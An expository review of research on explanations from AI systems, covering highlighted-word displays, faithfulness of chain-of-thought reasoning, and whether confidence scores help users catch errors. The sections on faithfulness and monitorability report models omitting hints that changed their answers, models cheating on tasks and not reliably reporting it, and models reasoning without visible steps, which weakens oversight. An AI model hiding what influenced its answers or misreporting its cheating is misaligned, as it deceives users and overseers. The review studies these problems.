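Prose explanations were uncommon when Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed 50 papers in 2020. The most common technique, used in 29 papers, was to score the importance of features such as words. The survey's display categories add up to 33 papers that showed scores through highlighting or similar visuals and six that mainly used natural language. The few papers that had people evaluate the explanations used between one and 25 evaluators.

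By 2026, the list of standard forms was longer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists written rationales alongside word scores and counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change to alter the output. It also discusses citations and step-by-step reasoning, which it calls "particularly contested" as a form of explanation. The older methods are still in use. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of LIME to highlight influential words in sentiment analysis and of SHAP to assess financial risk. The bigger change is that ordinary users now see a chatbot's reasons in the reply itself, whereas highlighting requires someone to build a display.

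### How people read highlighted words

One seemingly simple kind of explanation highlights words in a text, using darker colours for more important words. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people interpret the colours as intended. They showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word in some shade of red, and told them that the colours showed what had influenced an AI system. For one word in each sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so the colour was the only real information about importance. They then fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings to find out what besides colour had influenced the workers' answers.

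Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings, but they also rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger patch of colour. Ratings were lower in long sentences and rose as people worked through the experiment. Words with strong positive or negative feeling also got higher ratings, which suggests that people were partly reporting what would have mattered to them. One participant could not see why a full stop coloured red would be important, and gave it a 3. In the beer review, these effects would lead people to overestimate "delicious", which is long and emotional, and underestimate "but".

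Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and a fact-checking task, and again found effects of word length, sentence length and time. In a third study, 60 people saw scores from a real attribution method instead of random ones, and word length still had an effect. This study also compared three displays. Showing the scores as equal-width bars above the words removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the expected misreadings removed the drift over time but caused word length to distort readings in a different way. Neither the bars nor the adjusted colours corrected most of the other effects.

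The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) collected ratings from 100 people on sentences from Wikipedia. When the colours were random, a moderately coloured word such as "York" seemed more important if "New", just before it, was darker. A darker neighbour outside the phrase made the word seem less important. With real SHAP scores the pattern was different, and within phrases the word on the right had the influence. The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neighbouring colours influenced people's ratings in both experiments.

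One remedy is to colour larger units. *CafGa* (2025) describes a tool that scores words, sentences, paragraphs or any group of words the user selects. Ten people used it to build explanations, and participants later rated these human-made versions the most helpful in 64 percent of comparisons. In the beer review, a user could treat "flat but" as one unit, which would match how the classifier uses the two words.

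### Which displays people prefer

Singh (2023), in *How do different explanation presentation strategies of feature and data attribution techniques*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared displays for an automatic fact-checker. Twenty students saw claims such as "Mount Hood is in the Andes" with the system's verdict and an explanation. The explanations came from three methods, with two displays for each. ExPred is a model that selects the relevant words of a source text and bases its verdict on them. LIME gives every word a score, and a nearest-neighbour method finds similar claims in the training data. The students rated each display from 1 to 5 on five qualities, three of which appear here with the overall average:

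| Method and display | Visually appealing | Easy to understand | Convincing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExPred, selected words alone | 2.55 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 3.71 |
| ExPred, selected words highlighted in the full text | 3.45 | 4.10 | 4.55 | 4.03 |
| LIME, heat map over the full text | 1.90 | 1.80 | 2.45 | 2.15 |
| LIME, word clouds | 3.45 | 2.35 | 1.75 | 2.31 |
| Similar claims in boxes | 3.45 | 2.60 | 2.25 | 2.83 |
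| Similar claims on a graph | 3.25 | 2.45 | 2.40 | 2.63 |

Seventy percent of the students preferred seeing ExPred's highlights in the full text to seeing the selected words alone. LIME's heat map also kept the full text but coloured nearly all of it, which one student compared to "marking the whole book" with a highlighter. The word clouds looked much nicer than the heat map but were less convincing, apparently because the words had lost their context. Half the students also wanted a link to the source of ExPred's evidence to verify it.

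The fairest comparisons are between two displays of the same method, since the three methods also differ in what they pick out. Even these comparisons are tentative, because the sample was small and came from one technical university, everyone saw the methods in the same order, and the study recorded opinions without testing whether anyone spotted a wrong verdict. Opinions may be a poor guide to whether people spot errors. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* that people's ratings of free-text explanations did not reflect how useful the explanations were.

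### Order, detail and audience

With prose, a designer also has to decide whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. The reply about Brazil's population gave the "No" first, then the reasons, then the links. Hong and Roth compared short explanations that models wrote after answering with step-by-step reasoning that they wrote beforehand. The explanations written afterward improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of the models' answers by 3 to 4 points, and the reasoning written beforehand improved them by 18 to 24. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the models were told to be concise in one case and to work step by step in the other. Most of the gain also appeared when the reasoning was used to predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 on average. Much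 of the reasoning's value seems to have come from working out what the passage did and did not contain.

The right amount of detail depends on the reader. Danilevsky and colleagues compare two systems that solve mathematical word problems. One displays the sequence of operations that produced the answer, and the other adds text explaining the reasoning behind them. The operations alone may be enough for a technical user, but they don't show how the system derived them from the words of the problem. Similarly, a beer drinker who sees only coloured words has to work out how the system got from those words to its output.

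A system can leave some of the detail until the user asks for it. Singh recommended doing this with the text surrounding each claim in the lists of similar claims. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, studied which questions people would ask. Participants saw a prediction of someone's risk of heart disease with a basic explanation, and had one of three goals: to understand the prediction, to change it or to keep it the same. They then chose from six types of follow-up question. Whatever their goal, they most often chose to ask what would have to change to get a particular different prediction. The LIME table for the beer review already contains an answer to this question, since it shows that removing "delicious" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.80 to 0.20.

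The other choices varied enough with the user's goal that Maruf and colleagues recommend fitting explanations to it. A second experiment dealt with what users expect. In one example, a child whose current childcare was good got a priority place at a nursery, although the data suggested that such children were far more likely to go on the waiting list (54 percent against 11). The explanation first acknowledged this expectation, then said that the AI system had learned to treat children differently if their parents' employment was challenging and their health was average. People found such explanations especially valuable when they had expected a different outcome. These predictions came from tables of data, but the idea applies easily to the reader who wondered about "flat", whose explanation should begin with that word even though it has a smaller weight than "delicious".

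Fitting an explanation to its audience is difficult when members of the same audience disagree. *Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) describes a competition in textual entailment, where systems decide whether one text implies another. An optional task also required them to justify their decisions. *System Explanations* (Voorhees, 2021) reports a pilot study in which six judges, standing in for end users, rated how comprehensible such justifications were on a five-point scale from "Very Poor" to "Very Good". Their agreement was low, at about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than half of the justifications got at least one rating of "Poor" or worse and at least one of "Good" or better, and 32 received all five ratings.

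## Does the explanation describe how the model reached its answer?

Suppose a chatbot answers B to a multiple-choice physics question. When someone asks the question again and adds that a professor thinks the answer is C, the chatbot answers C and supports it with a paragraph of physics that never mentions the professor. The paragraph might convince most readers. But if the chatbot reliably answers B without the added line and C with it, the professor's opinion changed the answer.

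That paragraph is plausible, because it seems reasonable to a reader, but it is not faithful, because it leaves out what caused the output. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should evaluate the two properties separately. People's ratings measure only plausibility, because a person can judge whether a paragraph makes sense but can't see the computation it is supposed to describe.

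### Testing for the cause

To test faithfulness, researchers change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes. When an explanation highlights words, they can simply delete the top-scoring ones and run the classifier again, as in the earlier test of "Host" and "NNTP" on newsgroup posts. The result can still mislead. If a beer review contains both "delicious" and "superb", either word may be enough for a "positive" label, so deleting one changes nothing even though the classifier uses both. Deletion also leaves broken sentences unlike those in the model's training data, and that alone may change the output.

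With written reasoning, researchers can add something to the prompt that influences the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it, as in the professor example. They can also alter the reasoning trace itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues point out that a trace does not necessarily cause the answer that follows it. They cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. If a model gives the same answer after two sentences as it does after all ten, the other eight probably did nothing to produce it.

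*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers insert a false thought into a model's reasoning trace. For a question whose expected answer includes Einstein, they might add that the model should avoid him because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. They then check whether the answer changes and whether the model discloses the reason. The inserted thoughts affected outputs, and the models did not disclose them. So a trace can affect an answer even when the model's later explanation is unfaithful.

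All these tests are better at showing that an explanation is unfaithful than at confirming that it is faithful. An explanation that mentions the professor may still leave out another influence that nobody thought to test.

### The dispute over attention weights

Before chatbots, researchers' debates about faithfulness were mainly about attention. An attention layer gives each input word a weight and mixes the words' internal representations in those proportions. Developers could colour each word by its weight with almost no extra work, and many treated the result as an explanation.

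Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention weights as explanations in *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019). They found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that for many predictions a very different set of weights left the output nearly unchanged. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set the weights of chosen words to zero to see when the model's decision changed. They often had to zero many of the highest weights before it did, and choosing words by another ranking method usually changed it sooner.

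Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights one prediction at a time, with the rest of the model frozen, so a trained model might not produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention, the new weights were less useful to a simple test model than the original ones. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

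The dispute ended without agreement, partly because the two sides wanted different things from an explanation. But it did establish that a display taken directly from a model's internals can still need testing. Most of the models studied were recurrent networks with one or two attention layers. Current language models have many layers, each with many sets of attention weights, so one coloured text is even less clearly a summary of what they do.

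### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning looked more promising because it seems to report the steps themselves. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested it by adding biases to prompts. Some prompts included worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), and others suggested an answer. Both biases shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the 2023 paper as the origin of the planted-bias method.

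Those models wrote out steps because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models to produce long traces before they answer. Young reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six types of hint in questions given to two such models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The traces that left the hint out were longer, on average, than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length does not indicate whether it discloses what influenced the answer.

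Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), using 498 questions and the same six hint types. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier and a leaked answer key. The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint that had changed its answer ranged from 39.7 percent (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by hint type and was only 35.5 percent when the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer.

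The difference between the two DeepSeek figures, 39 and 89.9 percent, may partly reflect real progress within a year, but the studies used different graders, and deciding whether a trace "mentions" a hint takes judgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 points apart, so figures from different graders shouldn't be compared closely.

These rates also describe what models write in their traces, but many users read only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the traces and answers separately for words connected with each hint. The table covers 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint to a wrong answer.

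| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases. The most extreme example was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which used hint-related words in 93 percent of its traces but in none of its 819 answers. However, the search counted words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up in a trace of several thousand words for unrelated reasons, so the share of traces that discussed the hint is probably lower. That would be worse for users, because more of the influences would appear in neither the trace nor the answer.

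*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this way of measuring faithfulness, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A trace that works through the physics but omits the professor's opinion may well describe steps that helped produce the answer, in which case it is incomplete rather than false. This is a fair point about the meaning of "faithful", and it means that a rate of 39 percent does not make the other 61 percent fabrication. But the trace still leaves out the professor's opinion, which its reader would most want to know about.

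Planted hints are also unlike most of what people type into a chatbot. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful explanations without planting hints. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered "Yes" to both, or "No" to both, with a coherent argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and the researchers found preliminary evidence that a bias towards "Yes" or "No" was producing the answers. The rates of these contradictory pairs reached 13 percent for some production models, but were only 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on.

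These much lower numbers are compatible with the hint studies. Young and Chen count only answers that a hint had changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues planted no influence and could detect only contradictions between paired questions. Together, the results suggest that reasoning models seldom contradict themselves on plain questions like these, but that when something in the prompt does sway them, users can't rely on the explanation to mention it.

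### How much of the reasoning is visible in late 2026

A trace can describe the cause of an answer only if the model did the relevant work in writing, and models need to do this less and less. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

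In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues found a steadier trend, in which the length of task that models can complete without written reasoning doubles roughly every year. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) attributed this ability to better initial training and some changes in architecture. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though they call their measures imperfect proxies.

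A model that can answer without written steps may still use them when they are there. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of any further training. But many everyday questions need far less work than a 40-minute competition problem. A current model may not need written steps to answer them, and a user cannot tell whether the steps on the screen produced the answer.

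Asking a model how it reached its answer is not a dependable way to find out. When AISI tested models for cheating, meaning completing a task by unintended or unauthorised means, every model tried to cheat at least once. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and their traces often contained no reasoning about it.

### Can users tell?

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write suggestions with different kinds of explanation, including deliberately false accounts of the model's reasons. People rated each suggestion separately, and their agreement with "I trust this assistant" averaged close to 4 on a five-point scale for every kind of explanation, with no measurable difference between them. When people later ranked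 several suggestions side by side, they placed the ones with false explanations lower.

The simpler reading of the ranking is that a model told to give false reasons gives worse ones, not that people can spot an unfaithful explanation when they have something to compare it with. Participants said that irrelevant information made them trust a response less, and a reader can see that on the page. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that they only assumed the ordinary explanations were faithful. Their participants had nothing at stake and no correct headline to find. But the separate ratings are closer to normal use than the ranking, because a chatbot usually shows one reply at a time.

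*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested three systems that answer questions about images. The researchers gave the systems either a colour picture or a greyscale copy, so they knew when a system couldn't see colour. Participants always saw the colour version. Given a greyscale photograph and asked what season it was, one system answered "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The trees were green in the participants' version, but the system could not have seen that and probably wrote "green" because trees usually are.

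Half of the 160 participants saw only answers, and the other half saw explanations too. All the answers based on grey images were wrong, and the researchers hoped that the explanations would help people work out why. Instead, explanations raised the average rating of the systems' ability to recognise colours, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| System and image type | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
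|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, computer-drawn scenes | 1.69 | 1.93 |
| Uni-NLX, computer-drawn scenes | 1.84 | 2.27 |
| NLX-GPT, photographs | 1.73 | 2.36 |
| PJ-X, photographs | 1.71 | 2.25 |

Ratings for shapes, materials, scene understanding and overall competence also rose. Even the higher ratings were poor, so people were not completely fooled. They had little chance to learn any one system's weakness, because they saw a mixture of systems and of colour and grey inputs, and the systems were much weaker than current ones. The increase is still worrying, because readers take a mention of green trees as evidence that the system saw green, and in this study it was no evidence of that.

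Users may suspect that a reasoning trace does not show what the model actually did. Participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues rated reasoning traces and their summaries as the least helpful explanations for understanding how the model had reached its answer. But users with this general suspicion still don't know which explanations are unfaithful, and they can seldom tell from the text alone. A user who wants to know has to change the prompt, as researchers do, by asking again in a new conversation without giving an opinion, or by asking whether Y is bigger than X instead of whether X is bigger than Y.

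### When a sound argument is enough

One reply is that the user doesn't need a faithful explanation. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on how its writer thought of it, and the same goes for the arithmetic about Brazil's population. Such a user needs something closer to legibility and coverage, two properties that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates from faithfulness. Legibility means that a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage means that the reasoning includes everything needed to reach the output. If an argument has both, the user can check it line by line, even if the model wrote it after settling on the answer.

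The reply is right for anyone who can do the checking. It covers a good deal of ordinary use, including spreadsheet formulas, short calculations and claims with a source that the user opens. It stops working when the user cannot check, because they then have to go by how convincing the argument seems. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a model is right 80 percent of the time and produces a convincing argument for 95 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a convincingly argued answer is right is

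$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.90} \approx 0.81$$

The argument has changed a sensible reader's confidence in the answer by one percentage point. Knowing that the model had copied the professor's answer could change it much more, in either direction, depending on what the reader thought of the professor.

An unfaithful explanation misleads users even more when the opinion in the prompt is their own. Someone who writes "I think it's C, am I right?" and gets a C with reasons will probably feel that a second party has confirmed their view. If the model answered C because they suggested it, its agreement is no evidence that C is correct, and they could learn this only from a faithful explanation. Any reasons they can verify are still useful.

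A sound argument for an answer may help a user decide whether to accept it, but it is mostly inadequate for other purposes because it need not describe how the model reached the answer. A sound argument that a picture shows a wolf would not reveal that the classifier had relied on the snow. A well-argued rejection would not have told an applicant to St George's whether their surname had counted against them, but running the admissions program again with a different surname would have.

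## Do highlighted words and confidence scores help users catch errors?

Most experiments on highlighting and confidence scores date from 2019 to 2022. They tested text classifiers and early question-answering systems, which were much weaker than current chatbots and gave short outputs that were clearly right or wrong. Confidence scores helped people in some of these experiments. Highlighting often led people to accept more of the system's answers, including wrong ones.

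### The problem with the early successes

By 2020, several studies had reported that people made more accurate decisions when an AI system explained its predictions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed these studies and found that, with one possible exception from 2005, the AI would have done better with no person involved. Three of their cases were:

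| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Guessing someone's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrients in a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In studies like these, people can become more accurate just by copying the AI more often. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had already noticed this about the hotel-review research, where explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong.

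### An AI no better than its users

To test whether explanations can do more than this, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 completed each version of the experiment. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for book reviews, and others answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. People judging reviews earned a bonus if they scored above 90 percent, which they could not do just by copying the AI.

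One group had no help. All the others saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and some of them also saw an explanation in one of three forms:

- "Explain-Top-1" highlighted the words that counted most towards the recommended label.
- "Explain-Top-2" also highlighted the words that supported the other label, in a second colour.
- The adaptive explanation showed only the first set of highlights when the AI was confident, and both sets when its confidence fell below about 89 percent.

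The highlights for the reviews came from LIME, except in one extra version of the adaptive display, where a researcher picked the phrases by hand. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers used short arguments adapted from an exam-preparation book or written in its style.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89 percent, better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Those who also saw highlights for the recommended label reached 88 percent, a one-point difference that could easily be chance. People with AI help also outperformed both the AI and unaided people on the other two tasks, but no form of explanation reliably improved accuracy over showing the confidence score without one. The hand-picked phrases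 did no better than LIME's, although people preferred them. On beer reviews, 53 percent found the hand-picked explanations useful, compared with 38 percent for LIME's.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. Bansal and colleagues suggest how explanations can mislead, using the example of a review that opens with praise and ends with criticism. If only the praise is highlighted, a reader can easily stop there and miss the criticism.

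Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw highlights for its answer did 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes here were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed them and become more careful. About 30 percent of participants judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23 percent for beer and 11 percent for the LSAT. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and acknowledge that other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

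The adaptive explanations partly worked as intended, since people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But people's final accuracy didn't improve. Disagreeing with a doubtful recommendation helps only if the person then finds the right answer, and people still had to catch the rare mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

The experiment's own numbers suggest another reason why the highlights added so little. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews where its confidence was above the threshold, and on 18 of the 25 below it. Suppose someone copied the AI above the threshold and ignored it below, where they were right 82 percent of the time, like the people who worked alone. Their expected score would be

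$$0.5 \times 0.96 + 0.5 \times 0.82 = 0.89$$

This equals the score of the group that saw only confidence scores. The calculation assumes that people are as accurate as usual on reviews that are hard for the AI, which may overestimate their accuracy. Still, seven of the AI's eight errors had confidence scores below the threshold, so a simple rule based on the score could flag most of the errors that the highlights were supposed to help users catch.

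Of 409 written descriptions of how people had used the AI, 90 mentioned its confidence, and about a quarter of those gave a cut-off, usually between 80 and 100 percent. Only 5 percent of the people who had seen explanations said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9 percent said they had used them to read faster.

Every group with AI help saw a confidence score, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise from 82 to 89 percent came from the score and how much from the recommendation.

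### What a confidence score adds

A confidence score is the system's estimate of the probability that its output is right. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are correct. Neural networks' raw scores are often poorly calibrated, but developers can correct them using examples with known answers, as Bansal and colleagues did.

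*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of a calibrated confidence score separately. The system answered factual questions aloud using Wikipedia, and half of its answers were right. In each version, 75 people listened to 40 answers and accepted or rejected them. Those who heard only the answers judged 57.2 percent of them correctly. When the system also stated its confidence ("I am 37 percent confident that..."), they judged 68.1 percent correctly. Because half the answers were right, this means that discrimination, the gap between the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted, was about 36 percentage points with the score and 14 without it.

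In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which used census records instead of text, a calibrated score improved people's trust but not their decisions. Seventy-two people saw eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own guess and the model's. Some also saw the score, given as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

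When people couldn't see the model's confidence score, they switched to its answer at about the same rate whether the score was high or low. When they could see it, they switched far more often if it was above 80 percent. This is how calibrated trust should look, but their final answers were no more accurate. People had usually made the same guess already when the model's confidence was high, so switching changed little. When its confidence was low, people were unsure too, and their own guesses were no better than the model's.

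The two results fit together once the cost of rejecting an answer is taken into account. Let $c$ be the calibrated chance that the system is right and $h$ the chance that the user would be right without it. If rejecting the system's answer means using their own, users should reject it only when

$$h > c$$

In the income experiment, people were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so on average they had nothing to gain by overruling it, even when they saw a score. In González and colleagues' experiment, participants could accept or reject an answer without having one of their own. They gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for rejecting either. They could therefore do well by accepting any answer with a score above 50 percent, even if they knew nothing about the subject.

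So a score is most useful when the user can skip a question or look up the answer, or when the user and the system tend to make different mistakes. People and the AI made different mistakes on the beer reviews, since people found some of the AI's errors easy to spot and the AI was right on some reviews that people found hard.

Users also have to read the score correctly. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) asked 30 people whether medical abstracts belonged to the topics a classifier had assigned them. The classifier assigned a topic whenever its score passed 50 percent, so a score just above that meant very low confidence. The researchers explained this in a video, but some participants seem to have taken such scores to mean "somewhat confident".

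Seeing scores and highlighted sentences together did not significantly improve people's accuracy in this study (63.1 percent, against 60.0 without them), but it did make them feel more confident. Their average confidence in their own decisions rose from 3.70 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale, and their sense of understanding the system's predictions rose from 3.28 to 5.33.

More recent experiments also give mixed results. In a 2026 study by Cohen and colleagues that reused Bansal's LSAT explanations, people who saw the AI's answer with its predicted probabilities got 47.0 percent of questions right, against 48.5 percent for people who saw the answer alone. The probabilities made people more sceptical in general, so they accepted fewer right answers (55.0 percent instead of 62.5) but recovered from more wrong ones (35.0 instead of 27.5). *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments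 on checking AI-written sentences for factual errors. Displays that included the AI's verdict and confidence led to overreliance, while search results and evidence alone did not. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to an AI's answer.

Users might learn from experience to discount a score that is usually too high, but *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes why this is difficult. People have to track the system's errors over many interactions, work out how often answers at each confidence level are right, and change how they respond to each level.

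### Highlights chosen at random

If highlighted words help people judge a prediction, words picked at random should help less. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested this with 286 people, who labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not and then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's help. The classifiers were right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time. Some people saw four highlighted words per tweet that had driven the classifier's decision, some saw four random words, and some saw no highlights. Afterwards they filled in a trust questionnaire, with these average scores:

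| Classifier's accuracy | Truthful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected reported trust the most, and highlights did not raise it for any of the classifiers. Random highlights clearly lowered reported trust in the classifier with 76 percent accuracy, which suggests that people noticed when the highlighted words made no sense.

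People's behavior did not match the trust they reported. With the best classifier, which was 97 percent accurate, people who saw truthful highlights gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one in 36 percent of the cases where they could have done so. People who saw no highlights did this in only 6 percent of cases, although they reported the most trust. This difference is weak evidence that truthful explanations do harm, because the classifier made so few mistakes in 15 tweets that each person had roughly one chance to be misled, and the percentages depend on only about 30 decisions per group. The 76 percent classifier made three or four mistakes per person, and its rates were almost the same with truthful highlights, random ones or none (12, 13 and 11 percent).

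*Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (Rahimi and Jain, 2022) showed 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews, each with a classifier's label and five highlighted words, and asked whether the words strongly supported the label. The highlighted words were the most important ones to the classifier in five reviews and random in the other five. On average, people accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations but rejected only 2.41 of the five random ones.

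People could tell real highlights from random ones to some extent, but they accepted about half of the random ones. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who see a label and some marked words invent a connection between them. Or participants may have said yes because the label was obviously right for the review. The researchers assumed that all ten labels were correct, so their survey does not show whether highlights help anyone catch a wrong one.

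### Displays that add information

Highlighting a review only marks words that the reader can already see. González and colleagues gave people something new. In addition to the answer and confidence score, some participants got the Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer, or the whole passage around it. The system either read this text aloud or showed it on a screen:

| What people got with the answer | Correct decisions | Wrong answers accepted |
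|---|---|---|
| Confidence score, spoken | 68.1% | 40% |
| Score and sentence, spoken | 75.6% | 34% |
| Score and passage, spoken | 70.4% | not significantly below 40% |
| Score and sentence, on screen | 74.7% | 32% |
| Score and passage, on screen | 77.6% | 30% |

The spoken sentence helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which the highlights on beer reviews had not done. The full passage worked well on a screen, but hearing it read aloud was not significantly better than getting the score alone. The reading took 30 to 40 seconds, and nearly 65 percent of listeners thought it was too long. A summary that packed more information into one spoken sentence was not significantly better than the score alone either, perhaps because listeners could not go back over it. An explanation that works on a screen may therefore be a poor choice for a voice assistant.

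These figures may overstate how much the explanations help, for two reasons. The researchers removed questions where the system's answer was correct but the text it gave didn't support that answer. They also tested the score by itself only in speech, so the on-screen versions have no on-screen baseline.

People who were shown evidence still accepted about a third of the wrong answers. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence that described him as a Portuguese priest and friar but didn't mention adoption. Plausible but irrelevant passages like this accounted for 60 to 65 percent of users' errors.

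*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared highlights with similar examples from the training data. Its 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, guessed either people's professions from online biographies or income brackets from census data. They first did 16 cases alone, then again with the AI's prediction and an explanation, while thinking aloud. For half the cases, the explanation used LIME scores, shown as highlighted words for biographies and as bars for census data. For the other half, it showed the two most similar people in the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

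Combining the counts that Chen and colleagues report for the two tasks gives these shares of correct decisions:

| | Alone | With LIME scores | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| When the AI was wrong | 44% | 21% | 44% |

When the AI was right, people improved by the same amount with either explanation. When it was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 44 percent alone to 21 percent with LIME scores, but stayed about the same with examples. Nobody saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the prediction itself might have caused part of the drop.

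Participants' comments as they worked help explain the difference. One complained that the highlights made them "think less", and another described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography. With examples, people could read the case first and form their own view. They could also see whether the AI had been right about similar people, and any mistakes gave them a direct reason to doubt it.

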